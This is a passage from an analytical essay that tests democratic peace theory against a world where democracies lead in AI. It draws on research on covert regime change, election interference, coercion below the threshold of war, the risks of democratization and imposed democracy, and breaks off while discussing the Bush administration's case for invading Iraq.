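All of these causes depend on the leading country remaining a democracy. V-Dem's 2026 report, which covers 2025, moved the United States from its highest category, liberal democracy, to electoral democracy. The country's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell by about a quarter in one year. The ratings for elections held up, and the worst decline was in Congress's ability to check the president.

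Most studies of the democratic peace would still count the United States as a democracy, because their measures weigh elections heavily. But legislative checks are one of the few restraints that could protect an autocracy from attack by a democracy, and they can weaken while the country stays above the cut-off for a democracy. Small changes can also move a country across the cut-off. Polity gave the United States a score of +5 at the end of 2020, which counts as a democracy in Quackenbush and Rudy's study but not in studies with a cut-off of +6.

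The trend elsewhere looks poor too. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* reports that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 more democratic. The number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion (52 per cent of the world's population) in 2016 to 2.3 billion (28 per cent) in 2024. Most of the fall came from V-Dem no longer classifying India as a democracy. Without India, the number fell only from about 2.6 billion to 2.3 billion.

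AI didn't cause these declines, but it could make later ones harder to resist. Amodei thinks AI would help autocrats because it needs very few people to operate it, and that for the same reason it could let democratic governments get round the safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens. He wrote in January 2026 that some of these safeguards were already eroding in some democracies. He fears there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could seize power without anyone else's cooperation. By June he was warning that such a seizure could happen quickly or in secret. He also thinks companies could capture a state, as the East India Company in effect did.

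Von Knebel describes a slower route to the same result. Rulers in many countries extended the vote partly because they needed citizens to fight in mass armies, pay for wars and work in industries that required education. If AI does the fighting and the work, the rich have less to gain from sharing power, and rising inequality gives them more to lose from redistribution. Ben Garfinkel had already asked, in *Is Democracy a Fad?*, whether democracy might depend on the economic conditions that came with industrialisation.

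The loss of mass armies may not be decisive. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and remained a liberal democracy by V-Dem's measure for decades afterwards. Von Knebel's evidence comes from a review of other research, and he admits that there are few cases to generalise from. He also notes that governments would still need taxes, that economic growth has tended to make democracies more resilient, and that cheap drones might give citizens a new way to resist. But he cites a study that found that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they start becoming autocratic.

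If the leading country in a coalition stopped being a democracy, it would form a mixed pair with each democratic member. A coalition of the United States and 30 other democracies would lose 30 of its 465 democratic pairs, or about 6 per cent, but those pairs would matter most because they would include the member with the strongest AI.

Amodei's coalition would require its members to have safeguards against repression but leave each nation full authority over its own affairs. He doesn't explain what the other members should do if the United States abandoned those safeguards. They would have some leverage, since the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan and the machines that print them come from the Netherlands. But Taiwan depends on American protection from China, so it would probably be the last member to use that leverage.

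## Coercion below the threshold of war

A powerful country can coerce another for decades without appearing in the data on war. Suppose that Arden, one of the democracies in the earlier example, gains a large lead in AI over autocratic Corvia. Arden stops Corvia from buying advanced chips, hacks its refineries, secretly funds its opposition and reads its ministers' messages. Researchers would record no war, and probably no militarized dispute either, because Arden never openly threatened or used military force. If Corvia then fired on one of Arden's patrol boats, they would record a single dispute and list Corvia as the side that started it.

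Amodei worries about something similar in *The Adolescence of Technology*, though with an autocracy as the aggressor. He doubts nuclear deterrence partly because a country might be able to take over another with AI surveillance and propaganda alone, without there ever being a clear moment for a nuclear response. Such a takeover would not count as a war either.

Supporters of a democratic lead in AI could therefore be right that it would make war less likely, even if the leading democracies interfered in other countries more than before. The dyadic version of the democratic peace has the same problem, because democracies have interfered in each other's politics quite often.

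### Covert action against elected governments

*Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke, 2018) lists 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, based on declassified documents, congressional inquiries and journalism. The covert attempts included coups, assassination plots, aid to armed rebels and secret money for political parties. In 25 of them, the side the United States backed took power.

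Eighteen of the 64 covert attempts, or 28 per cent, targeted democracies. Democracies made up 34 per cent of the sample, which counts each country once per year, so the United States targeted them slightly less often than expected by chance. The difference was not statistically significant. In 44 attempts, the United States supported authoritarian forces, and at least six of these were meant to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government. Only eight of all the attempts were meant to bring democracy to an autocracy.

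Not all of the 18 cases against democracies on O'Rourke's list were attempted coups. The list includes CIA money for parties in France, Italy and Japan, where voters could still reject those parties. Forsythe (1992) has a shorter list of elected governments against which the United States threatened or used forcible covert action: Iran, Guatemala, Indonesia, Brazil, Chile and Nicaragua.

O'Rourke also found that covert action worked best against weak states, democracies and American allies. The government changed hands in about 70 per cent of attempts against allies, compared with 43 per cent against non-aligned countries and 10 per cent against Soviet allies. One reason is that a foreign power can influence a real election, which dictators don't hold. Some parties that received foreign support would have won anyway, so the success rate overstates the effect of covert action. Even so, the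 smaller members of a US-led coalition would resemble the countries that were easiest to interfere with.

Data on elections show a similar pattern. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin 2016) counts American and Soviet or Russian attempts to help or hurt one side in a foreign election. It includes an act only if the government intended to affect the result and either committed significant resources or took a significant risk, such as by paying for a campaign or endangering its relations with the country. For covert cases, Levin required strong evidence, such as an official admission or testimony from a participant.

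Dov Levin found 117 cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened in a foreign election to help one side. Of these, 81 were American and 36 Soviet or Russian. They affected about one in nine competitive national elections, and nearly two-thirds were covert. In the Philippines in 1953, the methods included drugging a candidate before a major press conference. On average, intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points.

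About 64 per cent of the targets scored at least +6 on the Polity scale, and 38 per cent had the top score of +10. Full democracies were targeted about as often as their share of competitive elections would predict. Levin's comparison combines both powers, so it doesn't show how the United States alone treated democracies.

Levin's totals also don't show that the Soviet Union interfered less than the United States. Most elections in the Soviet Union's Eastern European satellites weren't competitive, so its control over them falls outside the count. But his data undermine the common excuse that each power interfered because the other was already doing so, since the two backed opposing sides in only seven elections.

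### Chile, 1970 to 1973

Scholars have studied Chile especially closely because it had a long record of elections and many American documents are now public. Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the most votes in the presidential election of September 1970, and Chile's Congress confirmed him. The CIA tried to provoke a coup before he could take office. Plotters who had been in contact with the agency killed the head of the army, René Schneider, in a failed kidnapping.

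Allende took office on 3 November. According to the National Security Archive's *Showdown in Santiago*, President Nixon's advisers met three days later to discuss how to make his government fail or create conditions in which "a collapse or overthrow might be feasible". Nixon wanted his administration's public attitude to be "very cool and very correct" so that Allende could not use American hostility to rally support. The CIA then ran a covert programme against Allende until the Chilean military, led by General Augusto Pinochet, overthrew him in September 1973.

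Historians disagree about how much the United States contributed to Salvador Allende's fall. *What Constitutes Successful Covert Action?* concludes that the CIA did not instigate the 1973 coup, but knew that officers were plotting and probably appeared to condone it. Lockhart, in *How Effective Are Covert Operations?*, thinks that the CIA's interventions in Chilean elections were modestly effective at best and that shifting coalitions within Chile explain the results better. This disagreement matters more for deciding who was responsible for the coup than for the democratic peace, because the United States tried to bring down an elected government whether or not its efforts were decisive.

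In *Overt Peace, Covert War?*, Downes and Lilley (2010) used mainly declassified documents to test three explanations for the democratic peace against the Chilean case. They found the case "highly inconsistent" with the explanations based on democratic norms and on checks and balances. The case fits better with the theory that leaders who need many supporters avoid wars they might lose, since that theory gives a strong democracy little reason to spare a weak one. But even this theory has trouble explaining why American leaders chose operations that were likely to fail and likely to be exposed when they did.

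Scholars study Chile because the United States intervened there, so this single case can't show how often American leaders chose not to intervene out of respect for an elected government.

### The defence that democracy was failing

Jack Devine, a CIA officer who served in Chile at the time, has argued that the agency was protecting the country's democratic institutions. Kornbluh (2014), who disputes Devine's account, summarises him as claiming that Allende would have pushed Chile towards Cuban-style socialism and into the Soviet camp.

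In *Stasis or Decay?* (2013), Michael Poznansky turns this kind of belief into a theory. He argues that democracies restrain themselves towards a country they expect to remain democratic, but not towards one whose democracy they expect to collapse. He tests this by following American policy towards Chile from 1963 to 1973. A version of the thesis appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2015. According to Duck of Minerva's *Debating covert intervention and the democratic peace* (2015), it was contentious enough that the editors invited a sceptical referee to reply.

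Poznansky opens with President Kennedy's remark about the Dominican Republic after its dictator, Rafael Trujillo, was assassinated in 1961. Kennedy wanted a decent democracy there, but wouldn't rule out a continuation of Trujillo's regime until he was sure of avoiding one like Castro's. The theory probably describes how many American officials thought, but it is weaker as a justification for what they did.

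The CIA sought a coup before Allende took office, so it was acting on a prediction of how he would govern. His critics can point to August 1973, when the lower house of Congress accused his government of repeatedly violating the constitution. But Chile had held congressional elections that March, and Allende's opponents had won a majority of the votes. The 1973 coup then ended Chilean democracy for more than sixteen years.

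National interests can also affect whether a democracy seems to be failing, just as rivalry seems to have changed how Americans saw Germany before 1917. A government that wants to remove a foreign leader has a reason to believe he will become a dictator. And if the United States had mainly wanted to protect democracy, it probably would not have backed authoritarian forces so often.

According to *Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War*, democratic peace theorists also argue that the targets were not stable, long-established democracies, that covert action does not count as war in the Correlates of War data, and that secrecy gave liberal norms and institutions in the United States no chance to work. The secrecy argument explains why the peace failed to prevent covert action, but it also means that the restraint depends on the public finding out.

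Good Authority's *Why do democratic governments so often engage in violent covert actions?* offers a similar explanation. Governments use open violence only if they think they can persuade their citizens that it is legitimate, which is hard when the target is a fellow democracy. Poznansky and Scroggs (2016), in *Ballots and Blackmail*, found that democracies are also less likely to threaten each other with force. So democracies seem to avoid wars and open threats against each other much more reliably than they avoid secret operations.

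Publicity may not always help either. According to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*, surveys show that people in countries such as the United States don't object when their own government interferes in foreign elections.

### The tools that a lead in AI would supply

Amodei argues that blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to the Chinese Communist Party is perhaps the most important step democracies can take, and he compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Blocking sales involves no military force, so it would never count as a militarized dispute. When the United States introduced broad chip controls in October 2022, China's foreign ministry accused it of abusing export controls to preserve American technological hegemony. Defenders of the controls reply that no country has a right to buy another's most sensitive technology, especially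 for its army or secret police.

Coercion usually means threatening someone to make them do something. A country that would refuse to sell to China whatever China did isn't making a demand, so its refusal isn't coercion in that sense. Export controls become more coercive when relief from them depends on political concessions, or when they restrict other countries' trade. The 2022 American rules covered some chips made abroad with American technology, and the United States has also pressed the Dutch government to limit sales of chipmaking machines to China. The controls therefore put pressure on democratic allies as well as on China.

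Cyber operations can cause physical damage and still not count as disputes, because the people who code the data look for military force. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged a role. An Iranian official described it as electronic war. Defenders of such attacks consider them legitimate when they prevent something worse, such as an Iranian nuclear bomb or an air strike to stop Iran from building one.

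Governments view cyber intrusions differently when they are the target. US officials described Chinese hacking of American energy and water networks as preparation for disruptive attacks in a crisis, although the hackers had not shut anything down. Amodei thinks powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, which would let the leading country infiltrate other countries' networks on a much larger scale.

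Information campaigns wouldn't count as disputes either, even when a military runs them. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake social media accounts to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine in the Philippines, an ally with an elected government. Chinese officials often describe foreign efforts to influence their citizens as ideological infiltration. Defenders can distinguish deceiving people from giving them accurate information that their government censors. Amodei's hope for a device that dictators can't block is a hope for the latter.

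Amodei wants democracies never to use AI for mass propaganda on their own people, and he proposes that the world treat mass propaganda with powerful AI as a crime against humanity in some cases. He thinks such AI could in effect brainwash many people. If a democracy aimed this propaganda at an autocracy, it would harm ordinary citizens who did not choose their government, so a taboo that protects people only from their own rulers seems hard to justify.

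The broadest tool he proposes is the use of democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He doesn't say what this would involve. It could mean publishing evidence of corruption, sabotaging weapons programmes or helping dissidents to overthrow the government. Most of this would be missing from the data as long as it stayed secret.

He presents the proposal as a way to help democracies resist autocratic threats. But he also raises the possibility that autocracy will be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A government that believed this would have a reason to undermine every autocracy, even those that threatened nobody.

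American officials have reasoned this way before. In 1954 a panel led by General Jimmy Doolittle told President Eisenhower that the United States faced an enemy bent on world domination and that "hitherto acceptable norms of human conduct do not apply". In *Managing Covert Political Action*, Barry proposes judging covert operations by just war theory instead, which asks whether there is a just cause, whether other options have failed and whether the harm is proportionate. These tests would probably allow democracies to help Taiwan against Chinese hackers, which Amodei also wants, but a permanent campaign to weaken the Chinese state would be much harder to justify.

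Such a campaign would also probably fail, judging by the historical record. Of the 35 American attempts to support armed dissidents that O'Rourke studied, only 4 overthrew their targets, and operations inside the Soviet bloc did especially badly. AI might improve the odds, but China's security services would have AI too.

### Whether coercion is better than war

Coercion short of war is often better than war. Stuxnet did far less damage than an invasion of Iran would have. *Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War* suggests that democratic institutions may have prevented wars by forcing American presidents to act covertly. On this view, covert action is partly a sign that the democratic peace works.

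This is convincing only if the alternative was war. O'Rourke argues that secrecy can make an intervention seem worthwhile when it otherwise would not. Suppose a powerful democracy has quarrels with 100 countries. Without covert tools, it would go to war with five of them and leave the rest alone. With covert tools, it goes to war with two and secretly intervenes in 20 others. A study that counted only wars would show a 60 per cent improvement, even though the number of countries the democracy attacked or undermined had risen from 5 to 22.

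Whether this world is better depends on how harmful the wars and interventions would have been. Preventing three wars that each killed 100,000 people might justify a great deal of meddling in elections. But covert interventions can also kill people, and not only after a government falls. Levin has found that electoral interference can increase domestic terrorism in the target country, according to HKU Bulletin.

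Covert coercion can also lead to open conflict. O'Rourke compared how often countries had a militarized dispute with the United States within ten years.

| American covert action | Chance of a dispute within ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2% |
| Any attempt to replace the government | 35.2% |
| Successful attempt | 5.6% |
| Failed attempt | 50% |

Failed attempts are dangerous partly because they rarely stay secret. In more than 70 per cent of the covert operations, someone at the time publicly accused the United States of interfering. After a failure, the United States had to deal with a government that knew about the attempt to remove it.

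The United States did not choose its targets at random and might have clashed with these governments anyway. To reduce this problem, O'Rourke matched each target with two similar countries, based on factors such as democracy, military strength, alliances and past disputes. Failed attempts were still associated with more disputes. But it's hard to measure how hostile two governments were beforehand, so the 50 per cent figure probably overstates the effect. Whether a democracy's pressure might provoke an autocracy into a full-scale attack is a separate question.

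### What a fair measure of peace would include

A fair measure of the quality of peace between countries would include hostile acts that don't involve military force. Levin suggests including electoral interventions, since the side they are meant to defeat usually sees them as hostile. Researchers could add sanctions, technology controls, cyber operations and covert support for coups or rebels.

They would also need to give these acts different weights. If they counted every act equally, three refused export licences would count for more than one coup. It would be sensible to start by weighting each act by how much harm it did and how much choice it left the target. The 1954 coup gave Guatemalans no vote, so it would weigh more than American funding of an Italian party, which Italians could still vote against.

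Some successful coercion would still leave no attack to record. If Corvia's government expected to lose its electricity whenever it criticised Arden, it might stop criticising Arden. Researchers would have to look for changes in weaker countries' behaviour, such as how they voted at the United Nations or whom they traded with. This is much harder than counting attacks, because a country may also change its policy for its own reasons.

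The measure would have to apply equally to autocracies. China restricted imports of Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid, and it blocked trade with Lithuania after a dispute over Taiwan. Autocracies with a large lead in AI might coerce other countries more than democracies would. But a count based on government archives would be biased against democracies, because the United States has declassified many of its covert operations and China has released very little about its own.

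Evidence of covert operations also takes years to emerge. For this reason, Levin ended his count in 2000, sixteen years before he published it. With the same delay, researchers could not judge until about 2044 whether a democracy had used a lead in AI for covert operations in 2028.

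## Do new and imposed democracies bring peace?

Any argument that relies on the spread of democracy needs autocracies to become democracies. In the ten-state example, this happened instantly. Real countries take years to make the change, and many stall partway or return to autocracy. Some political scientists think countries are especially likely to go to war during those years.

### Voting before institutions

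President Clinton told Congress in 1994 that supporting new democracies would make the world safer, because democracies don't attack each other. The American political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder replied the following year that countries moving towards democracy had been more likely than others to go to war. They later narrowed the claim, arguing in *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War* (2002) that the risk of war is greatest when an autocracy democratizes only partly and its institutions are weak.

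In an established democracy, parties, courts, legislatures and independent newspapers keep political competition within limits. In an autocracy that has just opened up, these barely exist, but large numbers of people are already making demands. Politicians without a strong party appeal to nationalism. Generals, landowners and protected industries that did well under the old regime also need popular support to survive. Nationalism lets them claim to rule in the people's name without letting the people remove them, and they can accuse their opponents of working for a foreign enemy.

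Such politics can lead to war through bargains between interest groups. Before 1914, German landowners supported the navy that industrialists wanted, and industrialists supported tariffs on imported grain. The navy alarmed Britain and the tariffs hurt Russia, but neither group had much reason to give up its part of the bargain.

Politicians can also get trapped by their own rhetoric. Once the German government had told voters that enemies surrounded the country, groups such as the Navy League could attack it for doing too little about them. Mansfield and Snyder think the government provoked crises with France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 partly to win back prestige. Divided governments also struggle to make credible promises. In July 1914 the Austrian chief of staff asked who ruled in Berlin, the chancellor or the head of the army.

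Mansfield and Snyder's most detailed modern example is Turkey's invasion of Cyprus. Turkey had returned to elections in 1973 after a period of military control, and a socialist party and an Islamist party formed a coalition, though they agreed on little except a tough line on Cyprus. An earlier prime minister had fallen largely because he gave in to American pressure not to invade, so when Greek nationalists staged a coup on the island in 1974, each party feared that hesitating would hand power to the other or to the army. Mansfield and Snyder admit that a different Turkish government might have invaded too.

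### How much riskier a transition is

Mansfield and Snyder checked whether each independent state entered a war abroad, including a colonial war, in each year from 1816 to 1992. They used Polity scores to classify states as autocracies (below −6), democracies (above +6) or mixed regimes in between. They counted a country as an incomplete democratizer if it had moved from autocracy to a mixed regime over the previous five years, and as a complete one if it had reached democracy in that time.

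They measured institutional strength with an index from 0 to 10, with an average of 5.6. The index is higher when a country has settled rules for choosing leaders and when its central government holds more of the power. The table gives their estimates of the yearly chance of entering a war for a country that is not a major power and has no civil war.

| Institutional strength | Incomplete democratization | Complete democratization |
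|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.3% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The published coefficients imply that a country whose regime isn't changing has about a 2.4 per cent chance of war each year, and that incomplete democratization with very weak institutions makes war nearly five times as likely. If the risks stayed the same for five years, the chance of at least one war would be about 45 per cent for the democratizing country, compared with 11 per cent for the stable one.

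But the extra risk disappears at a score of just over 5, slightly below average. By these estimates, an autocracy with average institutions can partly democratize without becoming more likely to fight. The index is also an odd measure of strong institutions, because a country scores higher if its leader faces few constraints, so a well-organised dictatorship can score well.

Mansfield and Snyder also checked whether democratizing countries were being attacked as easy targets, and found that these countries tended to start wars. Those that reached full democracy were more likely to start wars in the first year or two, and those that stopped halfway were more likely to when the researchers looked back seven years or more. Countries becoming more autocratic showed little or no increase in risk.

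In a policy essay, Mansfield and Snyder add that democratizing countries do fight wars with democracies. This matters for a coalition that admits countries before they are fully democratic.

### A result that rests on few wars

Narang and Nelson (2009), in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?*, found very few cases in which incomplete democratizers with weak institutions took part in a war. They also found that the statistical link between such democratization and war depended entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War.

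An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 35 yearly observations of countries in the dangerous category and 4 of them include a war, a rate of 11 per cent. If 3 of those 4 observations come from one collapsing empire, leaving them out cuts the rate to 1 in 32, or 3 per cent, which is close to the ordinary risk.

The Ottoman case is awkward for the theory because the democratizing state was the one attacked. Army officers known as the Young Turks forced the sultan to restore the constitution in 1908, and elections followed. Italy attacked Ottoman Libya in 1911, and a league of Balkan states attacked the empire in 1912. Mansfield and Snyder had allowed for such cases, arguing that neighbours may attack a democratizing state because it looks weak now but could become dangerous later. That is plausible for the Balkan states, but allowing for such attacks makes the theory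 fit almost any war a democratizing country gets into.

Mansfield and Snyder (2009), in *Pathways to War in Democratic Transitions*, responded by restating their claim to cover civil as well as international wars. Civil war is a serious danger, but democratic peace theory isn't about it. A separate study of militarized disputes gives them better support because its results depend less on a few cases. It also found more conflict after incomplete democratization, but little extra after complete democratization.

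Later tests have mostly gone against the idea that democratization causes conflict. In *Democratization in Conflict Studies* (2016), Bernhard, Örsün and Bayer compared seven measures of regime change. The measures agreed closely about which countries were democratic but much less about when countries changed, and the results for conflict varied too widely to give the idea consistent support. Joint democracy was consistently linked to less conflict. Changes towards autocracy were linked to conflict more reliably than earlier research had recognised.

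The evidence is therefore too weak to say that becoming a democracy generally makes a country warlike. It may still do so in particular countries. The finding about autocracy raises a separate worry, because failed attempts at democracy usually end in a change towards autocracy.

### Transitions that stayed peaceful

Optimists can point to a long list of countries that became democracies without attacking anyone. Spain held free elections in 1977, two years after Franco's death, and its democracy survived an attempted coup in 1981. Portugal's transition ended its colonial wars. Officers tired of fighting in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau overthrew the dictatorship in 1974, and the new government gave up the colonies. Greece's military rulers fell in the summer of 1974, after their coup in Cyprus led to the Turkish invasion. The civilians who replaced them could have appealed to nationalism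 but decided not to fight Turkey over the island.

South Korea's military-backed government accepted direct presidential elections in 1987 after huge protests. Taiwan lifted martial law the same year and first elected its president directly in 1996. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan before that vote, so the transition caused a crisis, but the aggressor was the neighbouring autocracy.

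Eastern Europe after 1989 is probably the optimists' best case, because it had ethnic disputes that nationalists could exploit. Hungary and Romania had long quarreled over the Hungarian minority in Transylvania, where people died in ethnic clashes in March 1990. Both countries wanted to join NATO and the European Union, which expected applicants to settle such disputes, and in 1996 they signed a treaty that confirmed the border. Yugoslavia had no comparable offer at the crucial time, and power there was divided among ethnically defined republics. It broke up in a series of wars.

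These cases are consistent with Mansfield and Snyder, who expect little danger where institutions are strong. South Korea and Taiwan had capable civil services, and Spain had functioning courts. But nearly all of these countries also had American protection, the prospect of joining a group of rich democracies, or both, which suggests that outside help can make a transition safer. China could expect neither on the same terms, since it is too large to need protection and the only obvious group for it to join was designed partly to contain it.

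### Democracy imposed by force

Some new democracies begin when a foreign power removes the old government. Downes and Monten, in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), studied 70 cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century. Even interveners that sponsored elections and other democratic reforms had little success in building democracy unless the country was already economically developed, fairly homogeneous and experienced in representative government.

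Weak or poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards, according to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center.

West Germany and Japan are the standard examples of success, and they meet the conditions well. Both had industrial economies and educated populations before the war. Germany had been a democracy until 1933, and Japan had elected parliaments and party cabinets in the 1920s. The Allies defeated both completely and occupied them for years, and fear of the Soviet Union gave conservatives in both countries a reason to cooperate with the Americans. In Japan the occupiers kept the emperor and most of the civil service, so the government kept running. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly in the hope of spreading democracy, but Iraq met far fewer of these conditions.

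In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Downes studies two centuries of imposed regime change and finds that it makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, and doesn't reduce conflict between the intervener and the target. More than 40 per cent of target countries have a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an extract from one of his essays. Interveners often choose unstable countries, some of which would have had a civil war anyway, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of intervention alone.

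Downes gives two main reasons. Overthrowing a government can scatter its army, leaving thousands of armed men with a grievance and no pay. And a leader whom foreigners install has to please both his sponsors and his own people, who usually want different things, so he risks a revolt if he obeys the sponsors and another intervention if he doesn't. Laurent Kabila came to power in Congo in 1997 with the help of Rwandan and Ugandan troops. When he told the Rwandans to leave the next year, Rwanda and Uganda backed a new rebellion, and the war that followed drew in several other countries. Downes and O'Rourke use the Congo wars as their main case study in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2016), which finds that regime change damages relations with the intervener more often than it improves them.

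Reiter also argues in *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* that an invasion can wreck the roads, power stations and ministries that a new government depends on, and that officials with ties to the old regime may be in prison or banned from public service. People who can't get clean water are more likely to support an insurgency.

This research can help us judge what might follow if China's government fell. Nobody in the AI debate proposes to invade China, and its nuclear weapons would make an invasion absurd. China does fairly well on the conditions of development and homogeneity, since it is now an upper-middle-income country and more than 90 per cent of its people are Han Chinese. But it has almost no experience of representative government. Its only serious national elections were in the winter of 1912–13. An assassin killed the winning party's leader in March 1913,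 and the president banned the party later that year.

### Whether AI could open a closed country

In 2024, Amodei hoped that AI services dictators couldn't block would show citizens how many others shared their discontent. A revolution that began this way would fall between a home-grown one and an imposed one, because democracies would supply the services and citizens would bring about the change.

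The economist Timur Kuran used a similar idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Suppose ten people all want the ruler gone, but each will protest only after seeing a certain number of others do so. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first person's protest brings out the second, then the third, until all ten are in the street. If the second person needs to see two others instead of one, the first protests alone and goes to prison. All ten people oppose the ruler in both cases, but the government falls in the first and looks secure in the second.

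Information that made people a little braver could therefore bring down a government that had seemed stable for decades. Studies of real autocracies are less encouraging for Amodei, because they find that people often don't look for political information even when they can get it.

Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at two Beijing universities free tools to get past Chinese censorship. Access alone did little, since about half never used the tools and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. When Chen and Yang also paid students for a few months to answer quizzes about foreign news, many kept reading it after the payments stopped, and they became more critical of the government and remained so.

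Someone who would never look up a foreign newspaper might ask a chatbot about a factory accident or a hospital bill and get an honest answer. But people also use uncensored media to relax. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared East Germans who could receive West German television with people around Dresden, where the signal didn't reach. The viewers were more satisfied with the communist regime, probably because the programmes made life under it more bearable.

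Coordination seems to matter more than persuasion in producing protests. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, a Russian social network, during the protests of 2011. In cities with 10 per cent more users, about 19 per cent more people protested, although VK had if anything increased support for the government. Chinese censors seem to have drawn the same conclusion. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that the censors left up much criticism of officials but deleted posts that might bring people into the streets. An AI service would therefore have to help people organise in secret, despite the surveillance that dissidents already face.

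Who supplies the AI service might also matter. Mansfield and Snyder describe old elites accusing reformers of having ties to a foreign enemy. That accusation would be partly true if the reformers had planned their protests with an AI that a rival military coalition supplied for that purpose.

### A sudden opening in a nuclear-armed state

If Amodei's mechanism worked, it would probably work quickly, since protest cascades take weeks. Courts, parties and a professional press take years to build, so his method risks producing the kind of transition that Mansfield and Snyder fear, in which mass politics arrives long before the institutions to manage it. According to *Electing to Fight*, the Cato Institute's summary of their 2005 book, their findings call into question the American policy of pushing for democracy in China.

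The Soviet Union is the closest precedent. Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship from the mid-1980s and allowed competitive elections in 1989, and by the end of 1991 the country no longer existed. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters cut him off from the outside world and from his nuclear command equipment. Fighting broke out in Moldova, Georgia and Tajikistan, and between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Yet no one used a nuclear weapon, the army mostly refused to fire on crowds in Moscow, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up the warheads on their territory by 1996.

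Optimists can fairly count that as a success, although it depended on cooperation between Washington and Moscow and on leaders who accepted the loss of an empire. Russia's democracy then decayed, and Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. This fits the finding that moves towards autocracy are linked to conflict, and it means that the harm from a failed democratic opening can come decades later.

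Mansfield and Snyder list the Kargil war of 1999, which Pakistan started against India, among the wars that countries began after a transition to full democracy. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. The fighting stayed limited, but the generals who started it answered only loosely to Pakistan's elected government.

China would have some of the same problems. Its army answers to the Communist Party, not the state, so if the party split, it might be unclear who could give the army orders. Taiwan could become what Cyprus was in Turkey, the one issue on which rival factions dared not look weak. By Mansfield and Snyder's estimates, a major power that stopped halfway to democracy with weak institutions, scoring 3 on their index, would have a 22 per cent chance of entering a war each year, compared with about 8 per cent for a stable one. The criticisms of their data apply here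 too, and the data include no country like modern China.

The theory also gives reason for hope about China. It predicts little extra risk of war when a country with strong institutions democratizes, and China has a strong state. The outcome would depend on whether that state survived the fall of the Communist Party, as the Japanese civil service survived defeat, or collapsed with it, as the Soviet state did.

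### What a slower path would look like

Mansfield and Snyder advise outsiders to promote the rule of law, impartial courts and election commissions, trained journalists and competent officials before pressing an autocrat to hold fully competitive elections. Taiwan roughly followed this order. It held local elections from the 1950s and added some contested seats in the national legislature from 1969. The first real opposition party formed in 1986, and voters didn't remove the ruling party from the presidency until 2000.

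Thomas Carothers, an American expert on democracy promotion, called this advice a "sequencing fallacy" in 2007. Autocrats rarely build independent courts, because such courts would limit them. Waiting for good institutions may therefore mean waiting forever, while people live under repression that Amodei thinks AI could make permanent. The objection is strong because Taiwan's rulers opened up partly out of a need for American support and a wish to contrast themselves with Beijing, and few autocrats face that pressure.

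Amodei's June 2026 proposal is closer to the slower path than his uncensorable device is. A country that met its standards for coalition members would be building some of the institutions that Mansfield and Snyder want in place before competitive elections. But an autocrat would have to agree to it, and the Chinese leadership is unlikely to do so while the coalition is trying to deny it chips and weaken it from within.

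## The theory as a reason for the 2003 invasion of Iraq

The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is the best-known case of a government using the democratic peace to justify a policy. President George W. Bush argued that a democratic Iraq would help make the Middle East peaceful. Scholars disagree about how much this belief influenced his decision to invade.

### From Clinton to Bush

Before Bush took office, Clinton had used the finding in his 1994 State of the Union address to explain why the United States was helping reformers in Russia and the rest of the former Soviet bloc (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1994). Earlier in the speech he had listed "ethnic and nationalist tensions in many new democracies" among the dangers in the world, but he didn't connect them to the finding. According to Prins, in *Democratic Politics and Dispute Challenges*, Clinton later defended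 NATO's expansion into eastern Europe with a similarly Kantian picture of the future.

*Who Says Democracies Don't Fight?* (Owen, 2005) argues that the theory also informed American policy in Haiti. In 1994 Clinton threatened to invade the country, and its military rulers agreed to let the elected president return. The United States was restoring a government that Haitians had already chosen, whereas Iraq had no elected government to restore.

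### What the Bush administration said

In September 2002 the peace argument was only one theme among several. In the letter that opens the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002), Bush promised to "extend the peace by encouraging free and open societies on every continent". But he thought the gravest danger was that radicals would acquire weapons of mass destruction, and he said America would act against such threats "before they are fully formed". The administration called this pre-emption, although attacking a threat that has not yet formed is closer to preventive war. PBS NewsHour's *White House Sends National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002) reported that the doctrine would support a possible attack to oust Saddam Hussein.

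Bush made his main pre-war case for a democratic Iraq on 26 February 2003 at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. According to the White House's *President Discusses the Future of Iraq* (2003), he began by saying that Saddam was building and hiding weapons and had ties to terrorists. He then described how a free Iraq could inspire its neighbours and help the Palestinians towards a democratic state. His reason was that "stable and free nations do not breed the ideologies of murder".

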